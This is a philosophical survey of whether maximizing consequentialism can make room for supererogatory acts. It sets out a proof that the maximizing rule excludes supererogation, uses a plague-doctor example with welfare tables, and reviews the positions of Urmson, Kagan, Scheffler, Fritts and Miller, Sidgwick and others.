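# Can Maximizing Consequentialism Make Room for Supererogatory Acts?

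## What a maximizing theory would have to make room for

Consequentialism is a family of moral theories on which an act's moral status depends on how good its consequences are compared with those of the agent's alternatives. The standard example is utilitarianism, which ranks consequences by the total welfare they contain. A supererogatory act is morally good but goes beyond what duty requires. Ordinary moral thinking recognizes many such acts, but the simplest version of consequentialism seems to have no room for them. Consequentialists have disagreed for decades about whether to change the theory, reinterpret supererogation, or abandon the category.

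### The maximizing rule

A consequentialist theory has two parts. One is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. The other is a rule that turns the ranking into a verdict on each act: permissible, required or wrong. *Supererogation and Consequentialism*, a survey of how consequentialists have responded to the problem, begins with the most straightforward rule on offer:

> An act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has better consequences.

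An act is *required* (equivalently, "obligatory" or "a duty") when it is impermissible not to do it. According to maximizing act-consequentialism, if one act has better consequences than every alternative, the agent is required to do it, and every alternative is wrong.

The rule can permit more than one act. If two acts tie for first place, both are permissible. Portmore points out in *Consequentialism* that the same goes for outcomes that can't be compared, where neither is better and they aren't equally good, because an act is permissible as long as no available alternative is better.

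Portmore also treats the theory as a claim about what permissibility depends on, as well as about which acts are permissible. An act is permissible if, only if, "and ultimately because" it maximizes the good. Someone might believe that wrongness consists in God's forbidding an act, and that God forbids exactly those acts that fail to maximize the good. This believer would agree with the consequentialist about every case but would not be a consequentialist, because they disagree about what *makes* the acts wrong.

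The rule doesn't specify what makes consequences good. Bentham and Mill thought it was pleasure and the absence of pain, while other consequentialists count other things as well. Consequentialists also disagree about whether actual or expected consequences matter. Very little in the dispute over supererogation depends on these questions, so we can treat consequences as amounts of welfare known in advance.

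### Two marks of a supererogatory act

The standard example comes from the British philosopher J. O. Urmson. A squad of soldiers is practising with live hand grenades. One grenade slips and rolls close to the group, and a soldier throws himself on it, saving the others and losing his life. Two things seem true of what he did. He would have done nothing wrong by standing still. And what he did was morally better than standing still. Generalized, these become the two marks of a supererogatory act:

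- It is morally *optional*: permissible to do and permissible to omit.
- It is *morally better* than at least one other permissible alternative.

Neither mark is enough alone. *Supererogation and Consequentialism* gives an example of an act with only the first: someone in a café picks between two ice-cream flavours that they like equally, and the choice affects nobody else. Either choice is optional, but neither is supererogatory, because neither is morally better than the other. Repaying a debt has only the second mark. It is morally better than keeping the money, but it is required, because keeping the money is not permissible.

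A supererogatory act need not be the best one available. If someone has to give at least ten pounds to a cause and could give fifty or a hundred, giving fifty is already supererogatory.

The word "morally" also matters, because going beyond duty means doing more of what there is moral reason to do. Portmore observes that nobody considers it supererogatory to sweat more than one has to, since there is no moral reason to sweat.

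Many philosophers would want a richer definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), last revised in 2024, lists some candidates. On some accounts, the act must involve some sacrifice by the agent. On others, it must come from an altruistic intention, or must earn special merit, which would exclude small favours and good manners. The entry expresses doubt that any strict formal definition will do. The thin definition is still a good place to start here, because most of the richer ones keep its two conditions and add others. If a theory cannot allow any act to be both optional and morally better than a permissible alternative, adding a third condition will not help.

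The exception is a definition that replaces "morally better" in the second mark with "better for other people", as some authors do. This does change what a maximizing theory can accommodate, but it also seems to exclude some supererogatory acts. Portmore mentions the duty to develop one's talents, which plausibly does not require taking every opportunity to do so. Someone who takes more of those opportunities than the duty requires seems to have gone beyond it, even if nobody else benefits.

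### Where the challenge came from

The idea of supererogation is much older than the philosophical puzzle. The Latin root means paying out more than is due, and medieval Catholic theologians distinguished precepts, which bind everyone, from counsels of perfection such as poverty and celibacy. Luther and Calvin attacked the doctrine because they held that no one manages to do even what God strictly requires, so nothing anyone does can count as extra.

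The complaint against utilitarianism in particular goes back at least to 1914, when the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Kotarbinski published a short note called "Utilitarianism and The Ethics of Pity" in the journal *Nowe Tory*. The note stayed obscure. Rabinowicz's *Kotarbinski's Early Criticism of Utilitarianism* (2000) translates it into English and counts four objections in it. Kotarbinski argued that utilitarianism ignores the difference between preventing suffering and promoting happiness, leaves no room for supererogation, forbids self-sacrifice when it is "inefficient", and rules out genuine moral dilemmas. The second objection is that utilitarianism makes heroism compulsory when it does more good than harm, while the third is that utilitarianism makes heroism wrong when it does not.

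The modern debate started with Urmson's "Saints and Heroes" in 1958. Urmson objected to the habit, not limited to utilitarians, of sorting all acts into three categories. *Professor Urmson on 'saints and Heroes'*, an early reply defending the habit, quotes his description of it as "the trichotomy of duties, indifferent actions, and wrongdoing". Pybus, a later critic, summarizes the argument compactly in *'Saints and Heroes'*. Alongside the soldier who jumps on a grenade, Urmson described a doctor who volunteers to treat people in a plague-ridden city. Nobody could tell the other soldiers that they should have jumped on the grenade too, or reproach the doctors who stayed at home, so these acts are not duties. They are obviously not wrong either. But "permissible" is too weak a word for them, because choosing an ice cream is also permissible, and these acts deserve moral praise. Urmson concluded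 that a fourth category was needed.

Urmson thought that none of the main theories of the time, including consequentialism, Kantian ethics and G. E. Moore's intuitionism, had a straightforward way to add a fourth category for supererogatory acts. According to *Supererogation and Consequentialism*, he considered consequentialism the best placed of the three to do so.

### Values, requirements, and what the dispute is about

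Supererogation is awkward for a theory to handle because its two marks, being optional and being morally better, belong to different kinds of normative concept. Philosophers commonly divide normative concepts into the evaluative and the deontic, as Tappolet reports in *The normativity of evaluative concepts*. Evaluative concepts, such as good, bad, better and worse, concern value, so being morally better is an evaluative property. Deontic concepts concern what *Good and Ought in Argumentation* (2022) lists as obligations, permissions and prohibitions, so being optional is a deontic property.

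An act is required exactly when omitting it is not permissible, so anyone who knows which acts are permissible can work out the other deontic properties. Good and bad are not related in this way. Giving a kidney to a stranger is good, but it does not follow that keeping both is bad. Value also comes in degrees and has no natural upper limit, whereas a person can satisfy a requirement completely. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes supererogation as lying where the deontic and the evaluative meet.

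A consequentialist begins on the evaluative side, with the ranking, and gets the deontic side out of it by means of a rule. Whether there can be supererogatory acts therefore depends on the rule, and in particular on whether it ever counts two acts as permissible when one is better than the other. (The maximizing rule, on the face of it, never does.)

So far this has all been about which properties acts have. Two other topics constantly get mixed up with it.

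One is how people use moral words. "Ought" is the worst troublemaker. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* contrasts telling a friend that they ought to see the current Caravaggio exhibition, which is a recommendation, with telling a colleague that they ought to attend the next faculty meeting, which may well be a demand. A sentence like "the doctor ought to go" could be either, and finding out which one speakers usually mean is a job for linguistics. It might show what people believe about duty. It would not show whether the belief is true. If English had no word at all for supererogation, the soldier's act would be exactly as optional as it is now. (Urmson, as it happens, hardly used the word.)

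The other topic is praise and blame. Praise goes mainly to people, and it does not track the line between duty and what lies beyond it. People praise someone who does a plain duty while terrified, and may not bother to praise a supererogatory act that took no effort. Agents are also unreliable judges of whether their own acts were duties. Many who do heroic things say afterwards that they only did what they had to, although they would probably not say that everyone else in their position had to do the same.

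Urmson's own evidence is partly of this kind. Urmson argues that the doctors who stayed at home did nothing wrong because nobody could reproach them, which assumes a connection between wrongness and reproach. Pybus challenges that connection by pointing out that most people think honesty is morally required but do not go around demanding it of others. This is a fair warning, but it does little to weaken Urmson's argument about the doctors, because someone can keep quiet about a lie and still think the liar deserves reproach. The doctors who stayed at home do not seem to deserve even unspoken reproach, as Urmson noticed, and a maximizer who thinks they acted wrongly has to explain that away.

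Only the question about the properties of acts belongs to moral ontology, which covers which moral properties acts really have and what those properties depend on. Whether being supererogatory is a basic property or is built out of others is a further question. Facts about words and blame can be evidence about the properties of acts, but a theory that gets only those facts right has not made room for supererogatory acts.

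### A doctor and an epidemic

A simplified descendant of Urmson's plague doctor makes it possible to compare proposals with actual numbers. A doctor can stay at home or go to a village where there is an epidemic. The numbers are units of welfare:

| Act | Doctor | Villagers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go | 2 | 20 | 22 |

These are the only two options, and the doctor knows how both would turn out. The doctor has no employment contract and has made no promise to the villagers, and so has no special duty to them. Going would leave the doctor worse off by 8 and the villagers better off by 20, a net improvement of 12.

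Under the maximizing rule, Go is required and Stay is wrong, because Go has the better consequences (22 against 10). According to common sense, both are permissible and Go is morally better. A theory has to imply both common-sense judgments to make room for supererogation here.

The table lists the doctor's welfare separately from the villagers' (Portmore sets out examples the same way) because some proposals depend only on the total, others on what happens to other people, and others give the doctor's own losses extra weight. In this example, the total and the benefit to others are both higher for Go. But if the villagers stood to gain only 5, Go would total 7 against Stay's 10, and the maximizing rule would *forbid* the doctor to go. This is Kotarbinski's inefficient self-sacrifice, and a proposal that handles the original numbers well may still fail in this case.

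There are three things to ask about any proposal for fitting supererogation into the theory.

On a maximizing theory, the doctor morally ought to Go. Some philosophers use "must" for what is required and "ought" for what is best, which would allow a theory to imply that the doctor ought to Go without implying that the doctor must. If a proposal denies that the doctor ought to Go, it may still be a good moral theory, but it makes room for supererogation by giving up maximizing, and no one doubted that this was possible.

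The supererogatory act, Go, is better here by the measure that the "ought" maximizes, which is the total. But someone could also call Go better on other grounds, for instance because it does more for the villagers or takes more courage, and Go could be better on those grounds even if the two totals were equal. Anyone who brings in a second measure like this has to say why it counts as *moral* betterness, given that it plays no part in settling what the agent ought to do.

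Finally, the theory would have to make supererogation a property of acts, not only a feature of speech or practice. Even if Staying is wrong, blaming doctors who Stay might do more harm than good, or competent English speakers might never apply the word "duty" to going. A maximizer could then have a good explanation of why people believe in supererogatory acts, even though there would be none.

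## How the maximizing rule excludes supererogation

The conflict between the maximizing rule and supererogation can be proved in a few lines, and most attempts to make room for supererogation reject one of them.

1. Suppose that some act A is supererogatory.
2. Then A is morally better than some permissible alternative, B. (This is the second mark of a supererogatory act.)
3. If A is morally better than B, then A has better consequences than B.
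4. An act is permissible only if no available alternative has better consequences. (This is half of the maximizing rule.)
5. So B is not permissible, which contradicts line 2.
6. So no act is supererogatory.

In the doctor example, Go can be supererogatory only if Stay is permissible and morally worse, since Stay is the only alternative. But Go has a total of 22 and Stay has 10, so Stay is wrong because Go has better consequences. Changing the numbers doesn't help. If the villagers stand to gain less than 8, Go is wrong. If they stand to gain exactly 8, both acts total 10 and are permissible, but Go is no better than Stay.

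Line 3 adds an easily overlooked claim to the maximizing rule, which determines which acts are permissible but does not define "morally better". *Supererogation and Consequentialism* treats "no available act has better consequences" and "no available act is morally better" as two ways of making the same point, which is natural if consequences are all that matters morally.

The proof doesn't use the first mark, that A is optional, or require A to be the best act available. Suppose the person who has to give at least ten pounds could give fifty or a hundred, and larger gifts always have better consequences. The maximizing rule makes giving fifty wrong rather than obligatory, because giving a hundred would be better.

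The maximizing rule also excludes supererogation whatever the theory counts as good. Zimmerman (1993), in *Supererogation and Doing the Best One Can*, considers whether classical utilitarianism's hedonism is to blame, and points out that G. E. Moore's theory, which also counts knowledge and beauty as good, has the same problem. Vallentyne (2006), in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*, extends the point to non-consequentialist theories. If morality required people to maximize the value of their intentions, no permissible act would have a more valuable intention behind it than any other permissible act.

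Vallentyne also separates this problem from the more familiar complaint that utilitarianism demands too much. Ethical egoism, on which an act is permissible if and only if it maximizes the agent's own well-being, would require the doctor to stay at home. This is not an excessive sacrifice, but egoism has no more room for supererogation than utilitarianism does, so making a theory less demanding is not enough to make room for it.

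### Why ties don't help

Maximizing theories do allow some choice, because acts can tie for first place. Zimmerman illustrates this with an agent who has exactly four options:

| Act | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Optional |
| B | 10 | Optional |
| C | 5 | Wrong |
| D | 0 | Wrong |

A and B have the first mark of supererogation but not the second, because neither is better than a permissible alternative. Both are better than C and D, but C and D are not permissible. The only permissible alternative to each is the other, which is exactly as good.

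Supererogatory acts don't have to be what Zimmerman calls *fully optional*. An act is fully optional only if it is not obligatory and doing it doesn't fulfil any obligation. Someone might object that A and B aren't optional in this way, since C and D are wrong, so the agent is obliged to do either A or B, and doing A fulfils that obligation. But suppose the doctor has a third option, to go to the village and sell the patients fake medicine. By going there and treating them, the doctor fulfils an obligation not to cheat them, yet treating them is no less supererogatory. A maximizing theory can also allow fully optional acts in principle, if all four acts have a value of 10.

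Maximizing theories lack *discretionary* acts. In Zimmerman's sense, two acts are discretionary when it is up to the agent which to do even though they differ in value. Common sense regards Go and Stay as discretionary, although Go has a value of 22 and Stay a value of 10. The maximizing rule forbids the less valuable act, however small the difference.

Giving extra weight to the agent's own interests makes self-sacrifice optional only when the weighted totals tie. Suppose the doctor's welfare counts two and a half times as much as anyone else's. Stay then scores 25 (10 × 2.5), and Go also scores 25 (2 × 2.5, plus 20 for the villagers), so both are permissible. But if the villagers stand to gain 21, Go becomes obligatory, and if they stand to gain 19, Go becomes wrong. Zimmerman makes the same point with a choice between a charitable act and buying an expensive compact disc player. If the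 two tie, a marginally stronger interest in the player makes buying it obligatory and the charitable act wrong. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz, in *Supererogation and the Limits of Reasons*, call this kind of result absurd, because self-sacrifice should be optional over a range of losses to the agent and gains to others, not just when the two balance exactly.

Some theories of value would make ties less fragile. Vallentyne imagines a coarse-grained theory with only three grades: good for outcomes significantly better than the status quo, bad for outcomes significantly worse, and neutral for everything else. Many acts would then share the top grade. Another theory could treat two outcomes as incomparable whenever one is better for some people and worse for others. Go is better for the villagers and worse for the doctor, so neither act would be better than the other and both would be permissible,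 whatever the exact numbers.

On the incomparability view, the doctor may choose either option, but Go is still not supererogatory because it is no longer better than Stay. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz raise the same difficulty for Derek Parfit's suggestion that the reasons for and against a sacrifice may be only imprecisely equal, so that slightly strengthening one side doesn't break the tie. The incomparability view also oddly implies that an act can never be both better and optional, as a supererogatory act must be. If the doctor could help the villagers without anyone sacrificing anything, helping would be better and therefore required. If helping took a great sacrifice, it would be optional but no better than staying at home.

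### The good-ought tie-up

The maximizing rule is a special case of the good-ought tie-up, a thought that many non-consequentialists also find compelling, so rejecting consequentialism is not enough to solve the problem.

Archer, in *The Supererogatory and How Not to Accommodate It*, formulates the tie-up as the principle that an act is morally obligatory only if no available act is morally better. Read literally, this is too weak to exclude supererogation. If Go and Stay are both permissible, neither is obligatory, so the principle doesn't apply to either. Archer derives a contradiction by describing a supererogatory act as better than some *obligatory* alternative, but staying at home isn't obligatory for the doctor. Excluding supererogation requires something closer to the converse, that the morally best act is obligatory.

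The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reasoning for linking what is good to what is required. If an act is good, there are reasons to do it. If it is the best act available, those reasons outweigh the reasons for doing anything else. How, then, could someone avoid blame for not doing it?

Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz formulate the thought in terms of reasons and call it the Most Reason Principle: people are obliged to do whatever the reasons favour most. They add a corollary, that if you have more reason to do A than B, then B is wrong. They restrict the corollary to fully specific options, and to choices from a finite number of them. (If there were infinitely many options, each better than the last, the corollary would make every one of them wrong.)

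If we read the values in Zimmerman's example as strengths of reasons, A and B tie, so no single act has most reason behind it. The Most Reason Principle alone therefore doesn't settle whether C is wrong, but the corollary does, because there is more reason to do A than C.

Neither principle mentions consequences. The best thing to do, in this sense, is whatever the balance of reasons most favours, and it need not have the best outcome. Killing one person to save five might have the best outcome and still be a bad thing to do, because the one person's right not to be killed is itself a reason against it. So someone who believes in rights, promises and special obligations can consistently accept the Most Reason Principle.

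Vallentyne, citing the consequentialist Shelly Kagan, sets out an argument for the maximizing rule. The first premise is that an act is permissible only if moral reasons support it best. The second is that the value of consequences is always a moral reason and, leaving aside certain prior constraints, the only one. So an act is permissible only if it maximizes the value of consequences, perhaps within those constraints. Non-consequentialists reject the claim that only consequences count, but many of them keep the first premise, which is enough to cause trouble for supererogation.

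W. D. Ross held that several kinds of duty, such as keeping promises, don't derive from the value of outcomes. But he also held that there is a general duty to produce as much good as possible. As Zimmerman points out, the good done by helping someone more than one has promised to is then a reason of the kind that makes acts obligatory, so Ross seems no better placed than Moore to make room for supererogatory acts.

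### Why the principle is attractive

Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz motivate the principle with an example from Philippa Foot. You own a scarce drug. You can use all of it to save an acquaintance, Alex, or give a fifth of it to each of five other people and save them all. Most people think you have to save the five. They seem to infer that saving one life is good, saving five is better, so you must save the five.

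The inference looks much less secure if the drug belongs to Alex, who needs all of it to survive, because saving the five then seems optional. (There are limits, since Alex presumably may not use the drug to cure a headache if it could save a million lives.) So the original example is weaker evidence for the general principle than it seems. You have nothing at stake in it, so it fits equally well with a principle that people must do what is best unless that requires a large sacrifice from them.

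Even philosophers who believe in supererogation see the appeal of the principle. Joseph Raz, who defended supererogation in 1975, asked how anyone could be "permitted to refrain from action which is required by reason". Horgan and Timmons (2010) credit Raz with an especially clear statement of the problem and ask how a morally best act can "fail to be what one is morally required to do", though they go on to argue that it can. By contrast, *Must We Be Perfect?* defends the principle, arguing that the best possible action is always obligatory and that nothing goes beyond the call of duty.

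I think Raz's wording makes the problem look harder than it is, because "required by reason" already treats the balance of reasons as a requirement.

Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz distinguish three roles traditionally given to reasons: they *favour* acts (make them better things to do), *justify* them (make them permissible) and *require* them (make them obligatory). On their account, an act is permissible if no alternative has more requiring weight than the act has justifying weight. This excludes supererogation only when combined with a further assumption, which they call Equal Weight, that a reason favours, justifies and requires to the same degree.

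Suppose the reasons to Go have a weight of 22 and the reasons to Stay have a weight of 10. Given Equal Weight, the requiring weight of Go (22) exceeds the justifying weight of Stay (10), so Stay is wrong. But if the reasons to Stay had a justifying weight of 25 and still favoured it only to degree 10, Stay would be permissible even though Go would be better. Whether reasons can work like this is a substantive question that the meaning of "permissible" doesn't answer.

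### Required, forbidden or indifferent

The maximizing rule also produces the threefold classification that Urmson attacked. Take any two available acts. If one is better, the other is wrong. So if both are permissible, neither is better, and as far as morality is concerned the choice between them is like the choice between two ice-cream flavours. Benn (2018), in *The Enemy of the Good*, describes the result: every act that isn't morally indifferent is either required or forbidden. (Ties call for a small qualification. Zimmerman's A is neither required nor forbidden, and it matters morally that the agent does A and not D. What is required is doing A or B, and only the choice between those two is indifferent.)

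The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives Roderick Chisholm's more general version of the scheme, which divides acts into those that are good to do and bad not to do, those that are bad to do and good not to do, and those that are neither good to do nor bad not to do. Supererogatory acts don't fit, because they are good to do but not bad not to do.

Chisholm's scheme also suggests a counterpart to supererogatory acts, namely acts that are bad to do but not forbidden, which Zimmerman calls suberogatory. A minor example is lingering at a restaurant table while other people wait for it. If leaving promptly would be better, the maximizing rule makes lingering wrong, for the same reason it makes Stay wrong. The rule therefore excludes suberogatory acts as well as supererogatory ones.

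### What the proof assumes

Someone who denies that any act is supererogatory can accept the whole proof. Everyone else has to reject at least one of four assumptions behind it:

- **The same ranking determines which acts are better and which are permissible.** Line 3 depends on this. Vallentyne concedes that the proof fails if, for example, permissibility depends on consequences and moral betterness depends on intentions, but considers such a split highly implausible. Zimmerman had already argued in 1993 that any theory with room for supererogation needs some split of this kind, and had built a solution on it.
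- **Only the top of the ranking is permitted.** One could keep a single ranking and set the cutoff for permissibility lower down. Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, doubts that any cutoff will do, because some acts are worse for a good reason, such as the cost to the agent, while others are worse for no reason at all, and the two can't be told apart by their position on one scale.
- **"Ought" states a requirement.** The word doesn't appear in the proof, but people often arrive at line 4 from the thought that we ought to do what is best. Anyone who separates "ought" from "must" can keep that thought and still reject line 4.
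- **The working definition of supererogation is right.** Line 2 comes straight from it. If a supererogatory act only had to be better *for other people* than a permissible alternative, a tie in total welfare could leave room for one.

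## Denying that any act is supererogatory

The simplest reply to the proof is to accept it. On this view, the doctor is required to go to the village, and most people are mistaken about duty when they call such acts supererogatory. *Supererogation and Consequentialism* lists Fred Feldman and Shelly Kagan among the consequentialists who reply this way. Both hold that we ought always to do the best we can. This view is appealing partly because it explains obligation using two ideas that a moral theory needs anyway: which acts are possible and how good they are.

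The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that, on such a view, watching television for an evening is wrong if volunteering at a food bank would do more good, and volunteering is wrong if delivering medical aid in Africa would do more still. In *The limits of morality*, Kagan (1989) acknowledges that the claim that morality makes demands on every moment of our lives is "deeply counterintuitive. But it is true."

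### Kagan's challenge

In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, Kagan complains that most philosophers introduce the permission to do less than the best "without even a word in its defense". People's belief in the permission doesn't justify it. A justification has to explain why the doctor may stay, why the doctor may also go, and why going is admirable. It also must not permit too much. If the doctor could cure the villagers by pressing a button at home, nearly everyone would think that the doctor had to press it.

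Thomas Nagel's defence appeals to reasons that people's own projects give to them and not to anyone else. If you badly want to become a first-rate pianist, you have a strong reason to practise, but other people have little reason to care whether you do. Suppose that reasons of this kind favour Stay and outweigh the villagers' need. This would explain why the doctor may stay, but, as Kagan points out, it becomes mysterious why the doctor may go, since going would mean disregarding the weightier reasons. (David Heyd's view that the two kinds of reason can't be compared has the opposite fault: it can't explain why the doctor must press the button.)

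Samuel Scheffler's proposal accommodates all these judgments. As Kagan reconstructs it, agents may, but need not, multiply their own gains and losses by some number M when working out whether they may do less than the best. The doctor gains 8 by staying and the villagers lose 20, so Stay is permissible if M is at least 2.5. Go is permissible too, because the doctor is free not to use the multiplier. Pressing the button is still required, because the doctor gains nothing by not pressing it, so the multiplier makes no difference.

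Kagan objects that the multiplier would also permit people to *do* harm. If the doctor may stay at home, gaining 8 while the villagers lose 20, then the doctor may also steal the villagers' medicine for the same gain and loss. Kagan's example is killing a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. A smaller M would forbid the killing, but most people think nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Any M large enough to permit keeping the money also permits the killing. Eriksson (1991), writing in Swedish about Kagan's later book, gives a version with a million kronor. A theory with a separate prohibition on harming could avoid this result, but pure consequentialism has no such prohibition.

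Kagan also asks what justifies having a multiplier at all. Scheffler answers that people naturally care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impersonal value, and that morality should reflect this. But people's tendency to favour themselves doesn't show that they are permitted to.

These are good objections to particular defences, but they don't show that every defence must fail. Kagan ends his article cautiously, saying that *if* the intuition remains impossible to defend, we may have to face the possibility that it is wrong.

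Kagan argues more generally in *The Structure of Ordinary Morality*, a chapter of his 1989 book, that defenders of ordinary morality already believe in a standing reason to promote the good, which always has some weight even when other considerations override it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his overall strategy as starting from a duty to promote the good that every view recognizes, then arguing that nobody can justify the additions needed to limit it. The entry notes that this assumes, perhaps controversially, that limits are unacceptable without further justification.

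Calling the starting point a duty also takes for granted that the doctor is required to help the villagers. Believers in supererogation can agree that the doctor has a standing *reason* to help and still reject Equal Weight, the assumption that a reason requires an act as strongly as it favours that act.

### An argument that doesn't depend on consequentialism

In *Must We Be Perfect?*, Fritts and Miller reject supererogation. Their view, which they call moral perfectionism, is that the best available act is always obligatory, but they leave open whether consequences or something else makes an act best. They doubt, for example, that working for an hour and giving the £10 to a malaria charity is always better than spending the hour tutoring a struggling pupil. This makes their view much easier to live with than utilitarianism, but a maximizing consequentialist can't claim the same advantage,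 because if the donation has better consequences, the maximizer has to say that tutoring is wrong.

Their case against supererogation begins with the claim that no major moral theory predicts it. For Kant, an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty, so an act beyond duty seems to have none. Some Aristotelians think that virtuous acts hit a target, and that supererogatory acts are more virtuous than they need to be to hit it. But then someone has to explain why the target includes anything less than the most virtuous act. Fritts and Miller conclude that belief in supererogation rests mainly on intuitions about cases, and they offer several reasons to distrust these:

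- People overestimate themselves in many areas, such as intelligence, health and driving, and they overestimate their own moral goodness as well.
- After doing something good, or even imagining doing it, people tend to behave less well. Psychologists call this moral self-licensing.
- If almost everyone fell far short of their duties, people would probably lower the standard to something near the average, which would make it easier to compare themselves favourably with others.

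So people would tend to believe that they mostly do their duty, whether or not they do.

I think this evidence is weaker than it looks. People can overestimate how well they meet a standard without being wrong about what the standard is. Those who overestimate their own honesty, for example, may still know what honesty requires. Also, people who judge the doctor are usually judging someone else. Vanity could explain why doctors who stay at home feel innocent, but not why strangers agree with them. The suggestion about lowered standards does cover judgments about other people, but it is a conjecture, and it doesn't fit every duty, since people lie a lot and still think that lying is usually wrong.

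Fritts and Miller also ask how anyone could know how much duty requires if it requires less than the best act. The question is fair for borderline cases, but someone can be unsure exactly how much a rich person has to give and still be confident that pressing the button is required and jumping on the grenade isn't.

Fritts and Miller have a better explanation of why self-sacrificing acts seem special. Suppose that you carelessly miss a flight and arrive at 2 a.m. instead of 8 p.m., and your sister still comes to collect you. Rebecca Stangl suggested to them that coming at 2 a.m. is better than coming at 8 p.m. and seems to go beyond duty. Fritts and Miller reply that each pick-up may be the best thing your sister can do in the circumstances, and so required, but that the later one is more admirable because it is more selfless. In the same way, a perfectionist can admire the doctor who goes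 to the village far more than someone who does an easy duty. This explains why Go seems special, but not why Stay seems permissible.

Their positive argument is that perfectionism is simpler. It needs only two basic categories, obligatory and non-obligatory. "Ought" has a single meaning, which is that there are good moral reasons to do something, and it gets stronger as the reasons do. Obligation sits at the top of the scale instead of at some unexplained point in the middle. They compare this with the idea that omnipotence is a simpler property than very great but limited power.

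Simplicity favours one theory over another only when both explain the evidence equally well, as Fritts and Miller accept. So this argument works only if they have already explained away the intuition that Stay is permissible. Counting categories also favours theories with even fewer categories than theirs, such as Alastair Norcross's, which has no duties at all. And their account of "ought" doesn't imply perfectionism. If an "ought" is only as strong as the reasons behind it, the "ought" to Go is stronger than the "ought" to Stay, but it takes another premise to show that Stay is wrong.

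### Praise and blame as a substitute

If Stay is wrong, we need to explain why so few people blame the doctors who stay, and why people praise so highly the doctors who go. Sidgwick gives the classic utilitarian answer in *The Methods of Ethics* (7th ed., 1907).

Sidgwick admits that the distinction between excellence and strict duty "does not seem properly admissible in Utilitarianism". Utilitarians must hold that it is always wrong to knowingly do anything other than what one believes will produce the most happiness. He makes an exception only for excellences that are partly outside the control of the will, which doesn't make room for supererogatory acts, because people can choose to do them.

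Sidgwick nevertheless thinks that utilitarians should keep using the distinction when they judge other people. We naturally compare people with an average standard rather than our highest ideal, and admire those who rise above it. Encouraging this admiration is useful because people seem to need praise as well as blame to do their best. Blame and remorse are also painful, so using them is pointless where they would add little to happiness. Sidgwick concludes that we may reasonably praise any conduct that does more for happiness than an average person would have done in the circumstances, while continually trying to raise the average.

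Earlier in the same chapter, Sidgwick considers a utilitarian who follows a stricter rule of benevolence than society does. This person is right to recommend the rule to others in similar circumstances. But whether to condemn everyone who doesn't follow it is a different question, because condemnation annoys people and can provoke a reaction that weakens the utilitarian's good example.

Suppose a medical association is deciding whether to censure the doctor for staying at home. The censure would reduce the doctor's welfare by 2 units and make the next doctor in the same position 10 percentage points more likely to go. Since going produces a net gain of 12 units, the effect on the next doctor is worth 1.2 units. That is less than the 2 units the first doctor would lose, so the association should not censure the doctor.

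Now suppose the doctor went. Public praise would give the doctor 1 unit of pleasure without making anyone worse off, and would have the same effect on the next doctor. It would therefore be worth 2.2 units, so the association should praise the doctor.

The association behaves just as it might if Go were supererogatory. But Go still has the better consequences, so Stay is still wrong. Changing the effects of censure changes only what the association should do. If censure made the next doctor 20 percentage points more likely to go, it would be worth 2.4 and the association should censure, but the first doctor's act would be no more wrong than before.

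Henry West makes the general point, in a *Comment on “Supererogation for Utilitarianism,” by J. P. Vessel*, that utilitarianism can provide both a criterion of obligation and a criterion of praise and blame, and that the two need not agree. He describes supererogatory acts as acts beyond the call of duty that are praiseworthy but not blameworthy to omit. Separating the two criteria lets the maximizer say that an obligatory act is praiseworthy but not blameworthy to omit, but not that it goes beyond duty. If supererogatory acts didn't have to go beyond duty, Go could be both supererogatory and obligatory.

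Benn argues that the practical case for supererogation goes further than praise and blame. People with psychological perfectionism can be so afraid of falling short of a standard that they avoid trying to meet it, and Benn expects a morality that requires the best to have similar effects. If so, such a morality implies that people should be encouraged to *believe* that some acts are supererogatory. Maximizers can accept this argument without contradiction, since a false belief can be useful, but they then have to hope that most people keep disagreeing with them about supererogation.

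### Is anything missing?

Sidgwick's account explains a practice without making any act both optional and better than a permissible alternative. Someone who denies supererogation can say that this is the correct result. Similarly, a historian of witch trials has to explain why people made the accusations, but doesn't have to show that anyone was a witch.

This comparison is fair only if the explanation covers all the evidence, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't. As Urmson noticed, the doctors who stayed at home don't seem to deserve even unspoken reproach. Sidgwick's reasons for holding back blame hardly apply to unspoken reproach, because a private opinion you never act on won't distress anyone or influence the next doctor.

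A maximizer could say instead that the doctor acted wrongly but has an excuse. Fritts and Miller mention ignorance, practical inability and extreme demandingness as excuses. The doctor knows how both options would turn out and is able to go, which leaves only demandingness. But only wrong acts need excuses, and most people think the doctor was entitled to stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the same answer from critics of consequentialism, who say their objection is about what morality requires of people as well as what it blames them for. Fritts and Miller also leave open the possibility that "we are just really, really bad."

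Portmore's *Précis* of the book *Commonsense Consequentialism* gives a version of the demandingness objection that relies on more than intuitions about cases. Portmore gave up utilitarianism because it conflicts with moral rationalism, the claim that people always have decisive reason, all things considered, to do what they are morally obliged to do. Utilitarianism sometimes requires unreasonable sacrifices. If the doctor doesn't have decisive reason to go, then moral rationalism implies that going isn't obligatory. A maximizer has to reply either that staying would be unreasonable or that doing wrong is sometimes reasonable.

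*In defence of moral laxity* (Love of All Wisdom, 2024) defends a much more limited morality. It recommends making sure your actions are minimally permissible so that you can get on with the rest of your life. Maximizers can't give this advice, because for them the least that morality permits is also the best you can do.

People who deny supererogation usually reply that common sense has been wrong before, as when many societies accepted slavery. Skelton, in *Utilitarian Practical Ethics*, quotes Peter Singer's argument that a description of what most people think we ought to do can't establish what we ought to do. Singer adds that philosophy done without recognizing this can only preserve the status quo. The reply has some force, especially since well-off people benefit from believing that large donations are optional. But it counts equally against every popular moral belief, including the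 belief that people should do what is best. We need a more specific reason to think that common sense is wrong about supererogation.

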